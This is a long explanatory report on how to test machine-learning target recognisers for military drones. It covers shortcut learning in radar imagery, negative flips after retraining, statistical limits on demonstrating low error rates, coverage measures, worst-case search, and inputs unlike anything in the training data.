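Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

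Three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar images could have distinguished these rules, so the researchers needed images in which shape and position were no longer linked. An equivalent test for the drone would place tanks on grass and lorries on sand.

A bigger training set doesn't necessarily help. If armies mostly photograph tanks on training grounds, a million photographs will show the same link between tanks and training grounds as a thousand. The link can also be one that nobody thought to look for. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some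 hospitals had more cases than others.

### Radar images of military vehicles

Some of the best evidence of shortcuts in military data comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of these images from a US military research programme. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists its ten vehicle types, which include T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.

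Neural networks now correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how well a network could do without seeing the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on these frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

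A network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it because of how the images were collected. Images of the same vehicle type often share the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that the backgrounds also match between the training and test images, so a network that relies on them loses little accuracy in the standard test.

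The 73.3% shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. It doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses that information, since Shaya also got 98.5% from the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. Earlier studies that Shaya summarises give better evidence of whether it does. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background from a trained network's test images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% they got by hiding the vehicle. The blank areas may have caused some of that fall, because the network's training images had none. Heiligers and Huizing used heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer, and found that their network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

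Researchers have known about the problem since 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods exploited the shared background. Researchers still train networks on MSTAR, and a score of 99% on it still looks impressive, even though the background may account for part of that score.

### What happens in a new scene

ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger radar data set, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which its makers contrasted with MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, first with training and test images from the same scenes and then with test images from new scenes.

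| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the last column, the networks were trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles around a factory, in a city and in woodland. Removing most of the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background was causing some of the errors in the new scenes. But the network had scored 96.8% on unused images from its training scenes, so this recovered only 8 of the 74 points it had lost. Either other differences between the scenes mattered more, or the ground left around each vehicle was enough to keep causing errors.

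Training on more radar data didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network's 99.1% accuracy on whole MSTAR images. Its accuracy from the background alone was 79.2%, about 6 points higher than the ordinary network's. On whole images of ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, its accuracy was only 16.8%.

Shaya recommends reporting the background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs per setting. An army could require this in a contract. If the background-only score were high, the test team would know to vary the ground under the vehicles before trusting any other result.

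### The legend of the tank detector

People who warn about shortcuts often tell a story about the US Army. In the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the army photographed a forest without tanks on a cloudy day and the same forest with tanks on a sunny day. A neural network learned to separate the two sets, including photographs it had not been trained on. It then failed completely on a new batch of photographs because it had learned to recognise sunshine.

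The story of the neural network that was meant to recognise tanks in photographs but learned some other clue is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions and finds no original source for any of them. They disagree about whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the photographs came from the ground or from a satellite, and whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. The versions that blame the weather also disagree about whether the photographs with tanks or those without were taken on a cloudy day.

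Two parts of the background are better documented. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, where he had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had confirmed this. The essay's explanation is that people came to repeat his suggestion as fact. Kanal's group had in any case described a processing step that removed overall brightness from the images.

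The essay also argues that the mistake is less likely today, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained on a huge range of photographs. That is a fair point about brightness, but Shaya's main network had also started from ordinary photographs, and Shaya had adjusted the contrast of every radar image. Most of the vehicles could still be identified from the ground around them. MSTAR is a better warning than the legend, partly because it is true.

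### A missile detector with a new viewing angle

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed on 13 December, reports an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target recognition program did well with data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time.

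Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which stayed at about 90%. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. High confidence on wrong answers makes a confidence threshold almost useless. If the fictional drone's scores stayed near 0.90 from a new angle, its threshold of 0.80 would let nearly all the mistakes through.

Simpson gave no sample size and didn't explain how the Air Force had counted right answers. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case can't show which change lowered accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which is too broad, because the test involved one particular change of sensor and view. The same article cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for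 human analysts. Maven's rate fell to under 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

To isolate the effect of angle, Shaya trained each network on the same number of radar images per vehicle type and tested it at angles absent from its training data. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle. At the new angles, accuracy across all the networks averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. These were radar images of civilian vehicles, so the figures don't explain the missile case, but they show that a change of angle alone can sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that does well at its training angle.

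Angle is at least easy to check, because a weapon usually has data on where its sensor is pointing. Shaya suggests comparing the current angle with the nearest one in the training data for each vehicle type and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Underspecification

Two networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail in different ways, so a shortcut in the data can't be the whole problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Those test results give developers no reason to prefer one model to another, so which one they get depends on chance.

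In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

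Any two of the classifiers also gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected, because the classifiers were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet, and two classifiers that are both wrong can give different answers. Classifiers of a larger type, first trained on 300 million images, disagreed with each other less often, but still on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs.

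Suppose the contractor trains two recognisers for the drone with different random seeds, and both recognise 92% of the tanks on the range. In snow, which was absent from the training data, one might recognise 80% and the other 45%. The buyer can't tell from the range result which one is in the drone.

The buyer could also take advantage of underspecification by having the contractor train ten recognisers, test them all on images of snow, dusk and smoke, and keep the best. The test team should then test the chosen one on new images of those conditions, because the best of ten scores is usually partly due to luck.

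### Why retraining can change any answer

Suppose the army decides that the drone's warhead must not arm until it is 400 metres from the launch point. A programmer changes one number, and engineers use the traceability record to find the tests they need to repeat. Edits to hand-written code sometimes have surprising effects elsewhere, but the engineers can at least follow the connections.

Suppose the developers add 500 images of tanks in snow and retrain the recogniser. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, and the same weights help produce the answers for other images. The new tank images can therefore change the recogniser's answer for an image of a bus in summer, and no record links them to the bus.

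New data for some vehicles can make a model worse at recognising others. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 60. When none of the 40 vehicle types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then gave 30 of the types some images at 60 degrees, without increasing the total number of images per type. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the networks misclassified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. The networks had apparently learned to associate that angle with those 30 types. An army that updates its recogniser with new overhead images of the most common vehicles could likewise make it worse at recognising the rest from overhead.

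### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases. The two kinds of flip determine how the score changes:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

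Suppose an update raises the drone's accuracy from 95% to 96% on 1,000 stored images of tanks and civilian vehicles, but the drone now misclassifies 20 images that it classified correctly before.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20, so half of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version didn't make. The two accuracy figures alone don't show this, because they are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 40. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical updates that change overall accuracy equally, although one newly fails on 1 case in 10 and the other on 3 in 10.

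Which cases flip also matters. If the 20 are blurred images of assorted vehicles, most commanders would accept the update. If they are 20 ambulances that the old version did not identify as targets and the new one classifies as tanks, the update is worse than no update, whatever its score. Crews also learn which errors a weapon tends to make, so a crew used to double-checking combine harvesters won't know to double-check ambulances after the update.

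### How often cases newly fail

Negative flips are common even when no one has deliberately changed anything. Yan and colleagues trained the same design of network twice on the same photographs. The error rate hardly changed, but the second network got 6.44% of the test images wrong that the first had got right. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied a larger change, in which the new version had to recognise 1,000 kinds of object instead of 500. Their rows in the table count only images of the original 500 kinds.

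| Update | Errors before | Errors after | Newly failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, trained again (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Twice as many classes, same design (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% |
| Twice as many classes, larger network (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% |

The last row is the most awkward for a buyer, because the new version was clearly better, yet more than a quarter of its mistakes were on images that the old version had got right. Retraining only part of the network doesn't prevent this. In another experiment, Ricci and colleagues retrained just the final layer of a network when they added classes, and 7.08% of the cases newly failed. All these tasks have far more classes and errors than "tank or civilian vehicle", so the drone's rate would probably be lower.

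Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new releases of several open models. On one set of programming problems, after each of five updates, the new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that the old version had solved, or at least 8% of them. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth named the howler monkey instead.

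Testers would save a lot of work if they could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every kind of task, so a team that retested only the low-confidence cases would miss some new failures.

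Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A newer method from Ricci and colleagues cut the 6.14% in the table to 3.49% and also made fewer errors overall. An answer counts as right if it matches the label, so if the labels call distant bulldozers tanks, training the new version to imitate the old one helps preserve that mistake.

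### What to retest after an update

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. For hand-written code, engineers can often limit these tests to the parts that the change affects. After retraining, the test team has to assume that every result that depended on the old weights is no longer valid.

| Earlier result | After the developers retrain the recogniser |
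|---|---|
| Arming rule | Still valid if its code and inputs are the same |
| Recognition and false identification rates | Replay all stored images, then fly a sample of the passes |
| Confidence threshold of 0.80 | Choose it again, because the scores may have shifted |
| Haze tests and robustness proofs | Repeat them |
| Agreement between the workstation and the drone's chip | Convert the new model and compare the answers again |
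| Route planner | Retest it if it uses the recogniser's reports |

Robustness tests are easy to overlook after a model update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the updated model loses its robustness on particular cases. The new version could still recognise a tank in the original image but fail when someone slightly alters the image.

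Replaying stored images needs the fewest resources of these tests, provided the team saved the raw sensor data. The team should compare the two versions' results on each image as well as their totals. In the example above, analysts would need to review only the 50 images on which the versions disagree. They could also compare the versions on unlabelled images, as in differential testing.

The buyer can then set a limit on flips as well as on errors. It might accept an update only if at most 0.5% of cases newly fail and none of them involves an ambulance or school bus. The team should compare each version with the last one that went through full flight tests as well as with its predecessor. Ten updates that each break a different 0.4% of cases would all pass the 0.5% limit, but together they could break 4%.

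Stored images also become less useful as tests over time. After many versions, the developers will have learned which changes raise the score on those particular images, even if they never train on them. The enemy's vehicles will also have changed. The team therefore needs a steady supply of new test images, some of which it keeps from the developers.

### Drone updates in Ukraine

*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that developers run small models on cheap chips so they can retrain and replace them quickly as the battlefield changes. The training data come from companies' own battlefield operations, social media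 and the defence ministry, which lets companies train models on selected military data in a protected environment.

There is a strong case for frequent updates. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Suppose a new kind of netting cuts an old model's recognition rate from 92% to 50%, and retraining brings it back to 80%. The old model has the better test record, but it was tested on tanks without the netting. Refusing the update because 2% of the cases newly fail would be a mistake if those failures were harmless.

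But if the developers release a model every week and the full campaign of 1,200 flights takes three weeks, the results will apply to a version that crews have already replaced. A more realistic plan would be to replay the stored images overnight for every version, fly a few dozen passes over the newest targets before release, and repeat the full campaign every few months or after a change of sensor. Crews would need a way to return to the previous version if the new one performed badly.

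This plan leaves more untested than a peacetime buyer would accept, so it matters who makes the final decision to attack. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to reporters said they always leave that decision to a human operator. An operator who can see the target has a chance to catch a negative flip before the drone attacks. Without that check, the first evidence of the flip could be a strike on an ambulance.

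## How much a limited number of tests can show

The drone's full campaign of 1,200 flights can cover at most about 1% of the 115,200 combinations of distance, weather and other conditions. Testers of conventional weapons also rely on a small sample, because physical performance usually changes smoothly from one condition to the next.

### Testing a few points and filling in the rest

In a method called design of experiments, testers pick the conditions most likely to affect the result, choose a few values of each, test selected combinations and interpolate between them. AFOTEC (2009), the US Air Force's operational test centre, gives the example of the JDAM guided bomb. Planners listed many features of the battlefield, then used physics, earlier tests and operators' experience to pick four that might affect the outcome. *Design of Experiments*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test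 office, gives an example for data-fusion software with 54 combinations of conditions and four trials of each. The office judged those 216 trials adequate at the 95% confidence level.

Where trials fall in the operating range matters as well as how many there are. DOT&E (2013) warned that simple calculations of test size can't distinguish a good test design from a flawed one, because they don't account for this placement.

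Suppose the drone recognises 96% of tanks at 500 metres, 92% at 1,000 and 88% at 1,500. Interpolation predicts 94% at 750 metres, but the true figure could be 60%, perhaps because tanks of that apparent size were rare in the training images. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, design of experiments assumes that performance varies continuously with conditions, and uses the scatter of results at the tested points to set a limit on the error between them. Repeating the 500-metre and 1,000-metre passes a hundred times would measure those two figures very precisely but would not show the recognition rate at 750 metres.

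The guidebook suggests that the method might still measure average performance, though not the worst cases. This is plausible, since an average over many scenes can change fairly smoothly even when the outputs for single images don't.

### What a run of error-free tests shows

Suppose the drone flies past n civilian vehicles and names none of them as a tank. The calculation for the route planner's 20 straight passes also works here. If the trials are independent, the highest false identification rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

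(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a guide to testing systems that recognise people by their faces, fingers or eyes, calls this the "Rule of 3". The table applies the rule to the drone, assuming 100 passes a day.

| Rate to be shown | Error-free passes needed | Flying time |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| At most 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1 month |
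| At most 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 10 months |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 82 years |

In its own test, the drone named 7 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.3% for its true error rate. It recognised 92% of 200 tanks, which only supports a claim that it recognises at least about 88%. The drone's test results met both requirements, but they didn't show with 95% confidence that its true rates meet either one. A drone that truly misidentifies 1.3% of civilian vehicles would have about a one in four chance of making ten mistakes or fewer and passing.

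To show a mistake rate of at most 1% with 1,000 passes, the team could allow only four mistakes. A strict test can also reject good drones. If the buyer demands 299 passes without a mistake, a drone with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will fail 78% of the time. A test of 1,312 passes that allows seven mistakes protects the buyer equally well, and that drone would pass it about two times in three, so the extra flying mainly benefits a contractor with a good product.

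Measuring an error rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a limit. Mansfield and Wayman give a "Rule of 30", which requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At an error rate of 1% that takes about 3,000 trials, and at 0.1% about 30,000.

Testing a model on stored images is much cheaper than testing it in flight, and a computer can process 30,000 images quickly. But if 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would appear to make 900 mistakes, so testers can't use the images to show an error rate of one in 10,000 until someone corrects the labels.

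### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers faced this problem long before they put machine learning in weapons. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system whose chance of failure on a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

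Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another way is to run several separately written programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but if they share faults, it might be once in 10 million. In either case, testers could run the system for a century and would probably see no joint failure. Knight and Leveson found shared faults in programs that failed far more often than this.

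Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a month in use, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, partly because testers must also work out whether each answer is right.

These limits apply to a neural network as much as to hand-written code, because they don't depend on how the software was made. Engineers can sometimes supplement tests of hand-written code by reading the code or proving properties of it, but this is much harder for a neural network that recognises tanks. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

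An error limit of 1% is loose enough to test, but an army using the weapon on a large scale would need a much lower one. If 100 drones each see 10,000 civilian vehicles, an error rate of one in 10,000 means that 100 vehicles in total are mistaken for tanks. To expect no more than one such mistake, the army would need a rate of one in a million, which would take the 82 years of flying given in the table to demonstrate.

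### Frames from one video are not separate trials

A contractor may try to shorten testing by filming ten civilian vehicles from a drone, for 30 seconds each at ten frames a second, and counting each frame as a test. If the model makes no mistake in the 3,000 frames, the 3/n rule seems to show an error rate of at most 0.1%.

But consecutive frames show the same vehicle, on the same road, in the same light. If the model gets one frame right it will probably get the next one right too, so the second adds little. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each vehicle appears in m frames and ρ is the correlation between the results for frames of the same vehicle, then

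effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials in 3,000 frames | Approximate upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 24% |

With no mistakes, the team has no data from which to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count each vehicle as one trial, regardless of the number of frames, which gives ten trials.

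Real flights have the same weakness in a milder form. If the team's 1,000 passes used only 20 civilian vehicles, it has learned a lot about those 20 and much less about the thousands of other designs on the road. Mansfield and Wayman similarly say that ten samples from each of 100 volunteers don't give the certainty of one sample from each of 1,000. They call both the Rule of 3 and the Rule of 30 "over-optimistic" for this reason. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that the data in tests of vision systems can also cluster in ways nobody predicted. For example, a team might vary the vehicle and the road but fly every pass on hazy mornings.

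### War changes the conditions

Every figure so far also holds only if the test team drew its trials from the conditions in which the army will use the drone. The overall recognition rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs in the trials. Suppose the drone misses 6% of tanks in daylight and 60% of tanks under netting at dusk. If 95% of the test passes take place in daylight and the rest at dusk with the tanks under netting, the drone misses 8.7% overall and meets its requirement. An enemy who notices that tanks under netting survive at dusk will move most of them that way. Once 80% of the tanks are under netting at dusk and the rest are in daylight, the same drone, unchanged, misses 49%.

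When the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the test, a team can correct for this by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use. A car maker can do this when it sells in a country with more snow, but an army can't rely on it because the enemy chooses how often each condition occurs and can keep changing the mix. The miss rate in the worst condition the enemy can bring about is therefore more useful to a commander than any average.

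Civilian traffic changes too. People who flee a city may tie mattresses to their cars and drive in columns, so the false identification rate from a peacetime road may not hold either. More passes on the peacetime road would only make the wrong figure more precise. (Vehicles of a kind absent from the training data raise a further problem, since the model may have no correct class for them.)

### Coverage of code and of neurons

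Testers who can't say how likely a situation is can still measure how much they have tested. For hand-written software, they measure how much of the code the tests have run. Life-critical aviation software must meet a strict coverage standard called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the drone's rule allowed arming only at 300 metres or more and with a good position signal, the team would need one test with both conditions true, one with only the distance too short and one with only the signal bad.

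A neural network's code has few branching decisions, so one image can run all of it. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) ask what even perfect code coverage reveals about how the network responds to rare inputs.

*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons, the small units that make it up, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test image. The idea is that an inactive neuron may contain untested behaviour, like a line of code that has never run. In the paper's experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure at least distinguished between the networks, which code coverage didn't.

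Later work cast doubt on neuron coverage as a measure of testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that undiscovered failures remained after coverage reached 100%. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough check in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, some designed to increase neuron coverage, and measured how many of the altered images the networks got wrong. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between coverage and the defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

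Those defects were all deliberately altered images, so the study doesn't settle whether coverage helps to find ordinary mistakes. The researchers didn't go so far as to call the measure useless. Still, a contractor who reports 100% neuron coverage gives the buyer very little information.

Newer measures are based on how the neurons' outputs vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports basic flaws in NLC, a leading example. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a value of 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the team has done more testing. NLC's inventors had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests, since running +5 and −5 first gives 62.5 and running them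 last gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

### Coverage of conditions

Testers can instead count the conditions in the world that their tests include. A team can rarely test every combination of terrain, season, angle and so on, but it can try to include every pair of values, such as "snow" with "seen from above". Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible pairs, or larger groups, that appear in a set of data. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with four animals described by three yes-or-no features. The four animals include 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so coverage is 83%.

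The drone's six conditions have 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 12 values. Each pass tests one value of every condition and so covers 15 pairs of values, which greatly reduces the number of passes needed.

| Values considered together | Combinations to cover | Fewest passes that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 820 | 120 |
| 3 | 7,740 | 960 |
| 6 | 115,200 | 115,200 |

The team's 1,200 passes could easily include every pair. For ordinary software, this is strong evidence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that most software failures come from interactions among six or fewer inputs, which is why small test sets work so well. Nobody has established such a limit for image recognition. Test plans built to cover these combinations are called covering arrays, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists them among the methods that may not capture the full range of a learned model's behaviour.

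Combinatorial coverage is more useful for comparing two sets of data. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), from a US systems engineering research centre, describes a model that learned to detect aircraft in about 22,000 images of Southern California and did significantly worse in Northern California. Lanus and Freeman report no such drop in the opposite direction. The northern images included more of the southern pairs of conditions than the southern images did of the northern ones. A team can calculate the missing share before it flies:

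share missing = pairs in the new area that are absent from the training data / all pairs in the new area

The measure depends on counting the right conditions. To find them, researchers removed one combination of conditions at a time from an aircraft detector's training data, retrained the detector from scratch, and compared its results on images with and without that combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both missed aircraft and false alarms. Season affected only misses, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. But in Shaya's radar images, a new angle severely reduced accuracy, so an army can't assume that the conditions that matter for one sensor are the same for another.

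Aviation regulators in Europe want evidence that tests cover the whole range of intended conditions. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Dividing its five inputs into small ranges produced 55 million combinations. The researchers held two inputs fixed, which left 192,000, and found that 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations covered only 3.36% of these. They had not designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows how misleading a large number of tests can be.

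Stefani and colleagues then used physics to discard combinations that can't lead to a collision, such as those where one aircraft is too far above the other to reach it in the seconds remaining. This removed 60% of the combinations. Drone testers have no comparable law for identifying which mixtures of hedge, shadow and mud are harmless. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that even in aviation, researchers still lack a full process that meets the regulator's demands.

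A combination counts as covered after one test, even if the system gave the wrong answer. If it gave the right answer, it could still fail on the next image from the same combination. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, not by input coverage alone.

### Searching for the worst cases

In 1998 a National Academies panel recommended, in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, that operational tests put more emphasis on finding serious deficiencies, not just on certifying that a weapon meets its requirements. Learned models strengthen the case for this. Suppose the drone misses tanks in 50 of the 115,200 combinations. A team that picks 1,200 combinations at random has a 41% chance of trying at least one of the 50.

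A search uses the result of each test to choose the next. In a simulator, the drone's team could proceed like this:

1. Run a few dozen varied passes over a tank and find the one with the lowest confidence score, say 0.84.
2. Change one condition at a time, such as the sun's height or the amount of netting, and keep the change that lowers the score most.
3. Repeat until the score falls below the threshold of 0.80 and the drone misses the tank.

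If the team has access to the weights, it can also search among pixels. Harel-Canada and colleagues used attacks that calculate which small changes to an image will increase the model's error, then apply those changes within a set limit. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier studies of neuron coverage probably found faults through this kind of search rather than through high coverage.

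An automated search for failures works only if the scores that guide it get worse as it approaches one. The Air Force's missile detector stayed about 90% confident while it was mostly wrong, so its confidence could not have guided a search toward the failures. The guidebook adds that the available search tools all assume an accredited simulator, so a search can also end at a flaw in the simulated image that no real camera would record. The team has to recreate the worst cases on the range, as closely as it can, before attributing the failures to the model.

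The search results also don't give an error rate. If 40 of 500 searched cases fail, that doesn't mean the drone fails 8% of the time, because the team was looking for cases that would fail. If none of the 500 fail, the 3/n rule still doesn't apply, because they weren't random trials. The buyer needs both kinds of test and should ask for the results separately. The random trials should give a failure rate, with its upper limit, for stated conditions, and the search should give a list of the conditions in which the drone failed.

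## Novel inputs and target types missing from the training data

Even if the test team flew all 115,200 combinations of conditions, it would have tested only the vehicles parked on its range. On a real road, the drone will also encounter vehicles that are missing from both its training images and its tests. The right response to such a vehicle depends on what is new about it.

### Three kinds of novelty

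| What is new | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions | A T-72 tank, familiar from the training images, under snow for the first time | "Tank" |
| The variant | A T-72 with a metal cage over its turret | "Tank" |
| The class | A combine harvester, if the training images included no farm machinery | "None of the known classes" |

Researchers call a change of conditions "covariate shift" and the appearance of new classes "semantic shift". *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detector of unfamiliar images, counts only new classes as unfamiliar, because a classifier should still recognise a known class in poor light. A T-90 missing from the training images is a new variant of a known class if the model only has to answer "tank", but a new class if it has to name the type of tank. A requirement about unfamiliar vehicles therefore has to list the known classes.

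### Why a classifier gives everything a known name

Suppose the drone's model has four classes: tank, truck, bus and car. It calculates a raw score for each class and converts the four scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in "tank" = e^(tank score) / (sum of e^(score) over all four classes)

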